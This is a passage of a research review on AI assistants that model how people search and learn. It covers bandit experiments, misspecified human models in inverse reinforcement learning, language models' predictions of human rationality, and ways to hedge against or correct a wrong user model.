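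The best plan is to go right and then take the 1. Suppose an assistant recommends this plan, and the person follows each suggestion with probability p. Their average reward is (1 − p)/2 + p². If p is 0.3, they average 0.44, less than the 0.5 they would earn without help, because they sometimes accept the first suggestion and then ignore the second. The advice helps only if p is above one half. With people who seldom listened, an assistant that estimated p and the person's own habits did much better than one that always suggested the ideal action. Dieckow and Murena tested this in a small artificial world and left trials with people to future work.

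Hamburg University of Technology's *AI Copilots*, which describes the research of Murena's group, points out that much of the difficulty comes from the order in which the person and the assistant choose. If the person chooses first, the assistant can see their choice and respond to it. It needs to predict the person only when it has to choose first. It might therefore be simpler for the chemist to set the duration before the assistant sets the temperature, where the equipment allows it.

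*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports a test, with 1,600 people, of an assistant that moves first. Participants fought a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles by choosing one burning tile at a time to put out. An AI trained on the game rated the burning tiles and let the person choose only among those rated close to the best. The researchers varied how close the rating had to be, which gave people anything from almost no choice to a free choice.

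At the best setting, people did about 30% better than people playing alone and about 2% better than the AI did on its own. The researchers chose that setting using results from the same games, which may exaggerate the small gain over the AI. The large gain did not require a model of the person's beliefs or biases, only a measure of how well people did with more or less freedom.

This worked partly because the AI already played the game far better than people did. The chemist's assistant doesn't know the surface in advance, so it can't safely exclude every poor option. No version of the fire game's system had a user model, so the game doesn't test whether one would have helped.

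People may also choose their responses with the assistant's reaction in mind, which the user model leaves out. Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020), in *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, asked 21 people to help a program find the highest point of a curve. Only the participants could see the curve. In each round, the program used a Gaussian process and UCB to pick a place, and the participant told it how high the curve was there.

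Participants often gave false answers on purpose. For example, if the program was about to settle on a lower peak, an exaggerated height could make it search elsewhere. The program found high points faster with these answers than with true ones. Most participants had a technical background and all could see the program's estimates, which helped. In a small pilot without that display, people were much worse at steering the program.

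Khoshvishkaie and colleagues' simulated person always chooses the y with the highest score by their own beliefs, even if a different y would teach the assistant something important. But a chemist who knows that short runs work might choose one to show the assistant that they do, and the assistant would take this as evidence about the chemist's α and β. A proposal in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would model users as people with limited computing power who reason about the AI and give feedback in order to change it.

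Such signals matter more than usual in the cooperative search study because it bans communication. *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025) uses a language model to let designers talk to the program optimising their design. A chemist with such an assistant could tell it directly that short runs work.

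## What happens when the assistant's model of the person is wrong?

The assistant in the cooperative search study lost its advantage with one kind of person when C was 0, even though its user model was nearly correct. A wrong model can leave people worse off than having no assistant, for example when the assistant mistakes a learner for someone who already knows what they want. In the worst case, an assistant with a tiny error in its model of how people choose can infer the opposite of what a person wants. How often such cases arise is much less clear.

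### Taking a learner for someone who knows

Chan and colleagues also turned their example of the robot and the desk into a bandit problem for a person and an assistant. In each round, the person suggests an option, and the assistant then chooses that option or a different one. Only the person sees the reward, so the assistant has to work out from the suggestions which options give high rewards.

The assistant's task is easy if the person already knows the best option and only occasionally suggests another. The assistant can count the suggestions and always choose the most common one. Chan and colleagues proved that its expected regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts, whereas in an ordinary bandit problem it keeps growing.

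The same rule can fail permanently with a learner. Suppose that, in the earlier choice between a known option and an untried one, the known option has an average payoff of only 0.4, and the person is greedy, meaning that they always suggest what looks best so far. They start with the untried option, because its expected payoff is 0.5. If it fails, their estimate drops to 1/3 and they suggest the known option instead. If the assistant breaks ties in favour of the latest suggestion, it now uses the known option. The person learns nothing new from this, so they suggest the known option again in every later round, and the assistant counts each suggestion as more evidence that it is the best. But after one failure there is still a 36% chance that the other option is better, in which case the pair loses an average of 0.2 in every later round.

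A greedy person would get stuck even without the assistant, so the assistant only fails to help them, but it harms someone who would have got unstuck alone. If a person picks at random in one round out of ten, they return to the failed option about once every twenty rounds. Alone, they would then try it, and one success would raise their estimate to 1/2, enough for them to prefer it again. But an assistant that has seen them suggest the known option nine times and the failed option once will treat the next suggestion of the failed option as a mistake and override it, so they never see the success that would have changed their mind.

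An assistant that knows it is helping a learner can avoid this by trying every option itself at longer and longer intervals and otherwise following the person's most common suggestion. Chan and colleagues proved that the pair's average regret per round then shrinks to zero, as long as the person suggests the option with the best record more often than any other.

### Mistaking one kind of learner for another

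Chan and colleagues measured how much a wrong model lowers a person's score in simulated games of 50 rounds with four options. Each option gave 1 point or 0, and its chance of giving a point could be anything from 0 to 1. The best of the four gives 0.8 points per round on average, so a person who always chose it would score about 40. The researchers trained a separate neural network to assist each of six simulated people, then paired every assistant with every person.

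Five of the six people learn about the rewards as they go. The ε-greedy person picks at random one time in ten (ε = 0.1) and otherwise picks the option that has done best so far. The win-stay-lose-shift person repeats an option that has just given a reward and otherwise switches at random. The other learners use Thompson sampling, a noisy version of UCB, or the Gittins index, which is the best possible rule for someone who discounts future rewards and can play forever. The sixth person knows the rewards from the start but picks at random one time in ten.

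The table shows how many points each person gained or lost compared with playing alone. The columns show which kind of person the assistant expected.

| Actual person | ε-greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson | Noisy UCB | Gittins | Knows already |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
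| Thompson | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Noisy UCB | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Knows already | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

The ε-greedy person gained 2.13 points from an assistant with the right model. When the assistant assumed they already knew the payoffs, they lost 3.95 points, about a tenth of the possible winnings. The same mistake turned the win-stay-lose-shift person's gain of 3.75 into a loss of 1.97. Of the five learners, only the one using noisy UCB still benefited from an assistant that made this mistake.

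An assistant that expected the wrong kind of learner did less damage than one that expected no learning at all in 16 of the 20 possible mix-ups among the five learners. But it could still leave the person worse off than playing alone. This happened in seven of the 16 mix-ups that remain after excluding the four where the person was the Gittins player, who had little room to improve.

Some wrong models were much safer than others. The assistant trained to expect an ε-greedy person helped all four of the weaker learners, while the one trained to expect a Gittins player hurt everybody except the noisy UCB player. Chan and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps an assistant that trains with an ε-greedy person learns to give little weight to a single suggestion and to do some of the exploring itself, while a Gittins player explores so well that an assistant can learn to rely on them too much.

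Small differences in the table mean little, because the training was imperfect. The assistant that trained with the Gittins player lowered that player's score by 0.71 points, although it could have avoided any loss by copying every suggestion. Imperfect training could have produced other differences of that size.

In a separate test, the assistant watched five choices without intervening and estimated the options' payoffs. With the right model of an ε-greedy person, the probability density it gave the true payoffs typically rose to about 1.6 times its value before watching. When it wrongly assumed that the person already knew the payoffs, the density typically fell to 0.8 times that value. For three of the five learners, watching with this wrong model made the assistant's estimate worse than not watching.

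Changing who moves first made little difference to the overall pattern. In one version of the game, the assistant began each round by either choosing an option itself or letting the person choose. When it had trained with a learner, it first tried all the options to show the person each one's payoff, then let the person choose for a few rounds, and finally used the option they seemed to favour. When it had trained with someone who already knew the payoffs, it skipped the exploration.

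### Why a worse learner can be easier to help

The win-stay-lose-shift person is a poor learner who abandons an excellent option after one failure. The results imply that their regret was about 7.3 points when they played alone, compared with 3.2 for the Gittins player. With the right assistant it fell to 3.5, nearly as low as the Gittins player's.

People who repeat an option after it succeeds and switch after it fails are easy to help, because each suggestion reveals the last reward. If the assistant has just used the third option, it must have succeeded if the person suggests it again and failed if they suggest anything else. The assistant can therefore reconstruct every reward and play the game itself, whether or not the suggestions are good advice. Chan and colleagues proved that such a pair can do as well as the best possible single player.

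They also proved that no assistant can do well if the person's choices reveal too little. For example, to find the best of 50 options nine times in ten, the assistant needs at least four bits of information from those choices, which is the most that four yes-or-no answers can carry. In the simulations, pairs tended to have lower regret when the learner's first five suggestions revealed more about the best option (a correlation of −0.82 across a dozen learners). People who chose less randomly were generally easier to help.

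Slow belief revision hides this kind of information. The slow reviser from the earlier example tries the previously untried option again whether it succeeded or failed, so the assistant can't infer the result from their next suggestion. Someone with the same β who follows Bayes' rule would try it again only after a success, so the assistant could infer the result. The keen explorer from that example also tries it again either way. Both habits can therefore make a person harder to help, and may also directly reduce their reward.

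The chemist's assistant has an advantage here because it sees the yield and doesn't have to guess it from what the chemist does next, so it can use the chemist's choices to learn about the chemist. But the simulated learners in these games all followed simple rules, and none revised beliefs slowly, so the losses may be much larger or smaller with real people.

### When a small error becomes a large one

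These games show what happens with a few particular learners. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked more generally whether an assistant that is only slightly wrong about how people choose can be badly wrong about what they want.

A small error in the assistant's model can lead it to the wrong conclusion about what a person wants. In the paper's example, a person chooses a setting between 0 and 1, and may prefer low or high settings. The assistant's model is almost right, but it leaves out one quirk. A person who strongly prefers low settings is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting within a tiny window around one particular value, say 0.9. If the window is a trillionth of the range wide, the person chooses a setting in it less than one time in a thousand, so the model is still very accurate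 overall. But an assistant that sees only a single choice from that window will conclude that the person likes high settings.

Hong and colleagues proved that someone can construct a quirk of this kind for any set of observations, as long as the choices are continuous, like positions on a dial rather than items on a menu. They also explain that this shouldn't cause much worry, because the quirk has to fall on exactly the choices the assistant happened to observe, and a real person would seldom make those choices.

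They then looked for a condition that rules out such cases. Roughly, it requires that if a person's liking for something grows and an action becomes less attractive to them as a result, more of the same liking can't make that action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because they have come to like chocolate even more. The technical name for the condition is strong log-concavity, and it comes with a constant c, which is larger when choices respond more sharply to what the person wants. Under this condition,

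average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average error of the model

The model's error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Halving this divergence halves the limit on the reward error.

The limit can be very loose, though. Hong and colleagues also give a formula for how large the model's error can get when the assistant misjudges how much a person discounts the future. If a person has two actions to choose from, gets rewards of at most 1 per step, and values each step at 94% of the one before, while the assistant assumes 95%, the formula allows an error of up to 13.3. A model would be that far off if it gave a probability of one in 600,000 to something the person always does. The guarantee also leaves out errors from having too little data, because it compares the inferred reward with what a perfect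 model would have inferred from the same observations.

In the simulations, by contrast, a small error in the assistant's model of the person always led to a small error in the inferred reward. Some simulated people walked across a grid towards a goal, and either overestimated their control over where they went or cared too much about nearby rewards. Others steered a spacecraft to a landing pad, and the assistant had to infer where they were trying to land.

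One of these tests used programs whose training had stopped early as stand-ins for pilots who were still learning. Each program's skill stayed fixed while the assistant watched. The test therefore shows what happens when an assistant overestimates a beginner, but not what happens when a person's beliefs change from one choice to the next. Those changes cause the lock-in in the bandit game.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the spacecraft game. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an assistant that modelled them as experts would misjudge where they wanted to land. As the researchers moved the assistant's model closer to the players' real behaviour, the error shrank steadily. This is encouraging, but the intermediate models were mixtures of an expert and a program that imitated the ten players. The error may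 not shrink as steadily when a researcher improves a model by adding one human bias at a time.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how a real person can differ from each of three common models without misleading an assistant that has unlimited observations. In one model, the person always takes the best action. In the Boltzmann model, they choose by applying the softmax rule to the long-run value of each action. In the maximum causal entropy model, they trade reward against keeping their choices as random as possible. The table lists the differences allowed for each model.

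| Assistant's model | To infer the person's best plan correctly | To rank all plans correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | No difference allowed | Impossible even with the right model |
| Boltzmann | The person must take the best actions most often and every other action sometimes | The person may differ only in how random they are |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | The person may differ only in how random they are |

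The Boltzmann model is therefore the most robust, but it fails when the person explores excessively. An assistant using it can still tell which option a softmax chooser prefers when they take the worse one 27% of the time, because they take the better one more often. But the person with a β of 0.4 always takes the untried option on the last try, although it is worth less, so the assistant would conclude that they like it better. This mistake differs from overestimating β because the assistant is wrong about what the person wants as well as about their habits.

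None of the three models is robust to errors about how heavily the person discounts the future or what their actions lead to. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that there is no guarantee that a small error of either kind will do little harm. A year earlier, they had expected that it would do little. They measured the error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0, where the inferred and true rewards rank every plan alike, to 1, where they rank them in reverse. However small the mistake about discounting, this error is at least 0.5 for some reward.

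For example, a person might value a reward at the next step at 95% of its value now, and so be indifferent to an exchange that gains them 95 now and loses them 100 at the next step. An assistant that assumes 96% could explain the same indifference by inferring a gain of 96 and a loss of 100. If it later learns the right discount rate and acts for the person, it will treat the exchange as a profit of 1. Nothing in the person's behaviour limits the amounts, so the assistant could equally well have inferred a gain of 96 million and a loss of 100 million, and the imaginary profit would then outweigh everything the person really wants.

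An assistant that prefers explanations with modest rewards would avoid this particular mistake. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards may restore some guarantees, but the limits must not exclude what the person wants.

Skalse and Abate also proved that a small error in the predicted choices themselves can cause a large error in the inferred preferences. In the Boltzmann model with a temperature of 1, someone who likes A better than B by 0.001 picks A 50.025% of the time. If they like B better by the same amount, they pick A 49.975% of the time, so an error of a twentieth of a percentage point reverses the inference. Skalse and Abate's scale counts this as the largest possible error because it ignores how strongly a person feels, even though this person would hardly notice if the assistant gave them B.

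Hong and colleagues' measure has the opposite weakness because it compares the sizes of the inferred and true rewards. It would treat this reversal as a negligible error, but would treat it as a large error if the assistant multiplied every reward by a thousand, even though that doesn't change what the person prefers. Skalse and Abate make this objection and add that Hong and colleagues never establish whether their condition usually holds. They also object to the assumption that only one reward fits the observations best, since many usually do.

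The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the error in what an assistant infers stays in proportion to the error in its model of the person. Skalse and Abate show that an assistant has no such guarantee without those conditions. Neither result shows how common bad errors are with real people, and the ten spacecraft players are the only people in any of these studies.

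Skalse and Abate's theorems also assume that the person always chooses in the same way in the same situation, which isn't true of someone who is learning. One could try to extend the theory by counting a person's beliefs as part of their situation. The assistant would then have to model how those beliefs change after each result, and if it assumed Bayes' rule, it would be wrong about what a slow reviser's actions lead to. None of the standard models is robust to that kind of error. Neither paper extends the theory this way, and doing so would need its own proof.

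An assistant can also be wrong about which options a person had. In a later synthesis of this research, Skalse and Abate describe work showing that this mistake can be catastrophic. If the chemist never uses the highest temperature because the heater can't reach it, an assistant with no information about that limit may infer that the chemist dislikes high temperatures.

### Taking a careless choice for a careful one

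When a Boltzmann assistant has seen only one or two of a person's choices, misjudging how random the person is matters a lot, and it is usually worse to overestimate how carefully the person chooses than to underestimate it. The error doesn't matter if the assistant has unlimited observations.

Suppose a reaction is going wrong, and the chemist can press one button to correct the temperature or another to shut the reaction down. A careful chemist shuts it down 95% of the time if it is beyond saving and 5% of the time if a correction would work. A careless chemist presses whichever button is closer. If the two cases are equally likely and the chemist shuts the reaction down, an assistant that assumes the chemist is careful becomes 95% sure that no correction would have worked. If the chemist was in fact careless, the probability is still 50%, and the assistant may wrongly give up on a good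 recipe. An assistant that mistakes a careful chemist for a careless one stays at 50%. It misses useful evidence, but it doesn't become sure of anything false and can still ask.

### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

An assistant built on a large language model may have no explicit user model, but it still has to predict what people will do. Some language models have predicted that people will act far more rationally than they do.

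Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested this with nearly 10,000 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. They knew what share of people had picked each gamble. When they asked GPT-4o to reason step by step and predict a person's choice, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher average payout. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule, and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions.

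More capable models generally came closer to the rule, and so did models that reasoned before answering. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's correlation with the rule was only 0.28, but it was no better at judging people. GPT-4 Turbo, the only model whose answers the researchers analysed in detail, seemed to ignore the probabilities in some cases. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were closer to human choices.

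The test format explains part of the gap. With step-by-step reasoning, each model gave one answer per problem, in effect predicting that everyone would choose the same gamble. For three of the four models that the researchers tested both with and without this reasoning, it improved the correlation with people's choices but increased the average squared error. These models got better at picking the more popular gamble but worse at judging how popular it was. But when the researchers asked directly what share of people would choose each gamble, the answers followed the rule only slightly less closely, so the all-or-nothing format can't explain most of the result.

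The same study tested the reverse inference, from what people choose to what they want. The models saw pairs of decisions, such as someone taking one kind of candy instead of two others, and judged which decision was stronger evidence that the person liked that candy. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 decisions had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking in an earlier experiment. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, even though people often don't. An assistant like this would share its users' mistaken idea of how people behave, so they might not notice the mistake.

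Later tests with a number-guessing game suggest the same thing. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction (such as two-thirds) of the average wins. Random guesses average 50, so a player who expects random guesses should pick 33. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33 should pick 22, and so on down to 0. *Strategizing with AI* (2025) explains that economists designed the game to study how many of these steps a player takes. If a group's guesses average 30, the winning number is 20, and a player who reasoned all the way to 0 will probably lose.

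HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that language models often lost in this way. They expected too much logic from their human opponents, whether first-year students or experienced scientists. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. However, a low guess is weaker evidence than a direct prediction, because a model might also guess low if it had learned the textbook answer to a famous puzzle.

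In experiments on what models choose for themselves, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that models mostly made the choices that maximise expected utility, and reacted strongly to bad outcomes. An assistant that predicted the chemist's choices by working out what it would do in the same position would therefore expect too few mistakes.

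Newer models are not simply more rational, though. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. The models were on average more than twice as likely to pick the expensive one when the question framed the purchase as a treat rather than a practical need. People shift in the same direction because, according to the theory of human choice the researchers used, a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the model-framing combinations showed both changes.

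So a model can shift its choices the same way people do but for different reasons, and may then mispredict what people will do when the price changes. But Sun and colleagues compared the models with a theory and with earlier findings about people, not with people who answered the same questions.

None of these experiments asked a language model to predict the behavior of someone who searches and learns step by step, so we don't know whether such models expect people to follow Bayes' rule or to stop exploring at the right time. If they do, an assistant that sees the chemist repeat a failed recipe will probably conclude that the chemist has some good reason to like it, and most people watching might well conclude the same.

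## How can an assistant guard against a wrong model?

An assistant can try to improve its model of the person, or it can arrange the work to depend less on that model. Models trained on human choices now predict a person's next choice well in familiar tasks. But the chemist's assistant may gain more from simpler measures, such as asking the chemist a question or calculating how much new evidence should change the chemist's beliefs.

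### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

If nobody knows which biases a person has, a computer could try to learn them from the person's behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, did this with a neural network that predicts a person's moves from a map and the rewards on it. They first used maps where they knew what the person wanted, and adjusted the network until its predictions matched the person's moves, so that it captured the person's biases. On new maps, they kept the network fixed and adjusted the rewards until the predictions matched again, to infer what the person wanted there.

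This method needs assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies. One is that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and another is that the researchers know what the person wants in some of those tasks. A second version doesn't need that knowledge, but assumes that people plan almost optimally. It trains the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the inferred rewards together. When Shah and colleagues skipped the imitation training, the inferred rewards were almost useless.

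They tested both versions on twelve simulated people. Some were short-sighted or gave in to nearby rewards, and others were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Six chose consistently, and the other six had the same habits but chose erratically. The table shows how much of the possible reward an assistant earned by planning with the rewards it had inferred.

| Assistant's model of the person | Consistent people | Erratic people | Worst of the twelve |
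|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes the best choices | 87% | 47% | 7% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann choices | 75% | 85% | 71% |
| Network, learns biases from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 79% |
| Network, learns biases without known rewards | 87% | 86% | 76% |
| Exact planner, no learning | 96% | 48% | 9% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that an assistant gains less from learning people's biases than it loses by using a neural network, which only approximates planning, instead of an exact planner. That is true for the consistent people, with whom the exact planner did best. With the erratic people, though, the exact planner earned about half as much as the network that had learned from known rewards. Real people are seldom consistent, so the conclusion seems too pessimistic.

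The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. The network learned from 8,000 examples, each showing what a simulated person would do everywhere on a map, while the chemist's assistant sees 20 choices. The simulated people also knew the rewards from the start and kept the same bias on every map, but Shah and colleagues suspect that real people have different biases in different tasks.

### Models trained on millions of choices

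One way to get enough data is to pool the choices of many people. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B further trained on text transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contain more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Given an experiment's instructions and a person's choices and results so far, Centaur gives a probability for each possible next choice.

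Centaur assigned a typical probability of 64% to the choices made by people outside its training data, compared with 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks and 56% for Llama without the extra training. (These are geometric means, calculated from the reported log scores.) Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

It also did well on a three-option bandit task that was not in its training data. It gave people's choices a typical probability of 66%, compared with 54% for Llama and 38% for a specialised model. Guessing would give 33%, so the specialised model had barely generalised to this task and was easy to beat.

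However, predicting one choice at a time is easier than simulating a person. Suppose the chemist makes 20 runs and changes recipe twice. A model that always predicts the same recipe again correctly predicts 17 of the 19 runs after the first. But if an assistant uses that model to simulate the next ten runs, the simulated chemist never changes recipe.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found this kind of failure in Centaur. They let it play several tasks by itself, feeding its own choices back into it. In one task, the better of two options became the worse one after 50 rounds, and some simulated players never switched. In the Horizon Task, Centaur predicted people's next choices about as well as a specialised model did, but when it played alone, it didn't reproduce the way people explore more when they have more choices left.

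Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the Horizon Task alone, and concluded that it behaved much like people. It earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and gave a similar bonus to uncertain options. But a player can match people's average reward and still explore at the wrong times. The test of similar earnings was also lenient, because it allowed a difference of 3 points, slightly more than the standard deviation among the human players.

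With ten runs left, an assistant that plans by simulating futures, like the one in the cooperative search study, has to predict when the chemist will stop exploring. It needs only a good prediction of the chemist's next choice when one run is left.

The models that Oh and Gobet (2026) trained on Centaur's data for *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* use the results that people see. Oh and Gobet hid parts of the text from them to test critics' suspicion that such models merely continue patterns in a person's past choices and ignore the task. When they hid what the options were and how they had turned out, the models lost 76% of what they had learned and did worse than chance.

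They also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could predict new people's choices in familiar experiments as well as one with 70 billion. The smaller model would help an assistant that has to simulate thousands of choices before each action. But in 18 new experiments, only three of their 14 trained models predicted choices better than the best model without such training. An assistant for an unusual kind of search might gain nothing from the training.

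Even a perfect prediction of what a person will do leaves out the reason, which the assistant may need. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition. If Centaur correctly predicts that the chemist will repeat a failed run, the assistant can set the temperature accordingly. But whether the assistant should explain the failure again or point out that few runs remain depends on why the chemist would repeat it.

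### Hedging between models

An assistant that can't tell which model is right can keep several and look for an action that does reasonably well under all of them. In the last run, the low temperature yields 70, while the high one yields 100 if the chemist switches to a short run and 30 otherwise. An assistant that looks only at the worst case will pick the low temperature, even if there is a 99% chance of a switch. It then gives up about 29 points on average to avoid a 1% chance of yielding 30. Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, called this kind of rule "absurdly conservative" for most real decisions.

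Under a milder rule, the assistant compares each action with the best one under each model and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. The high temperature could fall short by 40 points and the low one by 30, so the assistant still picks the low one. If the low temperature yielded only 60 points, the high one could fall short by 30 and the low one by 40, so the assistant would pick the high one. Under the worst-case rule, it would still pick the low one.

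The Boltzmann assumption works like a hedge because it allows for people who make mistakes. In Shah and colleagues' results, an assistant that used it did 12 percentage points worse with consistent people than one that assumed people make the best choices, but 37 percentage points better with erratic people. In Chan and colleagues' bandit games, the assistant trained with an ε-greedy person had the smallest worst-case loss across the six simulated people (1.09 points) and also the highest average gain (0.72), so choosing it to limit losses would not have reduced the average gain.

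Hedging protects an assistant only against the possibilities it considers. Khoshvishkaie and colleagues' assistant averages over many values of α and β, but none of them fits a chemist who miscounts the remaining runs or who began with firm beliefs. As the assistant sees more of the chemist's choices, Bayes' rule concentrates probability on whichever wrong pair of values fits best, and by the end the assistant is averaging over nearly identical models of the chemist. Including different kinds of people would help, but the assistant would need more simulations, and so more time, to cover them.

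### Asking the person

The assistant could instead ask the chemist which duration they would use at the high temperature. If it thinks the chemist is equally likely to switch or not, it should choose the low temperature when it can't ask, and get 70 points. With an answer, it gets 100 half the time and 70 otherwise, an average of 85, so the answer is worth 15 points. If the chemist's answers are right only 80% of the time, an answer is worth 8 points.

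The calculation fails when the assistant is confident and wrong. If it gives a switch a 90% chance, it values the answer at 4 points, and at 99% it values it at 0.4. An assistant with a badly wrong model may therefore not ask. One safeguard would be to ask whenever the person does something that was very unlikely under the model, even if the calculated value of the answer is low.

Questions also take up the person's time, which matters more as people supervise several AI agents at once. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, studied agents that share one busy person and each lack a fact they need. At each step, an agent can search existing records for the fact or work on other parts of its task, and it can also ask the person.

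Looking becomes less worthwhile with every failure, since the fact may not be in the records at all. Let r be the probability that the records contain it, and s the chance of finding it in one attempt if they do. After k failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

r·s·(1 − s)ᵏ / (1 − r + r·(1 − s)ᵏ)

When r is 0.6 and s is 0.5, this chance is 30% on the first attempt and 21%, 14% and 8% on the next three. The chemist's assistant might check a lab notebook for what the chemist believed before the first run, and ask the chemist after two or three failed attempts.

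An agent with plenty of other work should sometimes ask sooner, because the person can answer while it works. The chemist's assistant is often in this position, since it can ask while a reaction is running. Wang and colleagues also proved that the agents can't decide whose question comes first by scoring each question separately, because the right order depends on all the questions waiting.

Their own method calculates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other because both need the same person. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its costs averaged 0.07% above the lowest possible and were 18% to 31% below those of three common rules for when to ask. In a test with language-model agents that handled purchases, it again had the lowest average cost.

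The method assumes that the person's answers are correct. This is reasonable for a question about a delivery date but less reasonable for one about a habit, as the card players' descriptions of their own thresholds suggest. The chemist can probably report what they expect from a long run, or what they plan to do next, more accurately than how much they like to explore.

### Letting a computer combine the evidence

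Slow belief revision matters less if a computer does the revising. Edwards proposed this for military intelligence in the 1960s. In his system, people judge how strongly each piece of evidence favours one possibility over another, and a computer combines their judgements by Bayes' rule.

To test it, Edwards had 34 students learn an invented history of the world up to 1975. They read up to 18 sequences of 60 reports from radar stations, spies and satellites, and judged whether various wars were about to break out. One group judged each report separately, estimating how many times more likely that report was if a given war was coming than if peace would last. A computer multiplied these ratios. The other groups kept a running estimate of the war's likelihood in their heads, and gave it as odds, a probability or a fair price for insurance against the war.

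The groups largely agreed about which wars the reports made more likely, but not about how much. Where the computer's odds on a war reached 99 to 1, the fitted odds from the same reports were 4.6 to 1 for the people who gave probabilities, 4 to 1 for those who gave odds and 1.9 to 1 for those who priced insurance. This doesn't show that the computer's odds were better, because the world was invented and had no right answer.

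Edwards's report also describes an experiment by Phillips in which six student journalists saw pairs of letters taken from either the beginnings or the endings of words in their own articles. The pair "th", for instance, began words about 12 times as often as it ended them. After ten pairs, the journalists' running odds were about a twentieth of the correct odds when the pairs came from beginnings, and less than a thousandth when they came from endings.

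Phillips also had the journalists judge each letter pair separately, then combined the judgements by Bayes' rule. One set of combined odds was too extreme and another pointed to the wrong answer. The journalists had tended to overestimate how often pairs begin words, and multiplying their ratios compounded the error. If someone overestimates each ratio by a factor of 1.2, the combined odds are about 6 times too high after ten pairs. One journalist's factor was about 3, which compounds to nearly 60,000 over the same ten pairs.

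After Phillips divided out each person's average bias, the combined odds were between the correct odds and the journalists' own running odds. He could do this only because he knew the right answers, so an assistant would need some practice questions with known answers to do the same. The system can also fail if people understand the problem differently from its designers. In a 1963 experiment on guessing the targets of bombs, participants used a simpler idea of how bombs fall than the researchers intended, and the computer did slightly worse than people alone.

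Showing people the computer's running total was also a mistake. In a follow-up with 11 of the students, the logarithm of the combined odds moved only about 65% as far when the students could see the total as when they couldn't. They seem to have adjusted their judgements to get a total that looked right. The chemist should therefore judge a new result before looking at the assistant's current estimate.

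In the cooperative search study, the assistant sees every yield and can do this arithmetic. The chemist would supply what the assistant can't measure, such as how much to trust an old thermometer, or whether two good yields share the same error. If the chemist then chose durations from the computed surface, α would no longer matter. But the chemist might only partly trust the surface, in which case the assistant would need a model of how the chemist responds to advice.

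### Changing what the person tries

An assistant that shares the controls can also limit the damage from excessive exploration. Suppose the assistant sets the temperature and a chemist sets the duration. Yields range evenly from 60 to 70 across the durations at one temperature, and from 20 to 90 at another. If the chemist picks durations almost at random, the first temperature is better because its average yield is 65, compared with 55 at the second. However, the chemist can't find the yield of 90 at the first temperature.

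*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) tested a more direct correction, in which a robot can replace a person's choice with its own. The simulated person was too cautious because they used a version of UCB that gave losses extra weight and misjudged probabilities. The robot was given the exact form and strength of this bias. It worked out which rewards would explain the person's choices, removed the distortion and picked the option with the best average reward.

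| Agent | Total reward when the risky option is better | Total reward when the safe option is better |
|---|---|---|
| UCB without the bias | 100.4 | 155.9 |
| Cautious person alone | 82.0 | 161.4 |
| Cautious person with robot | 84.1 | 159.2 |

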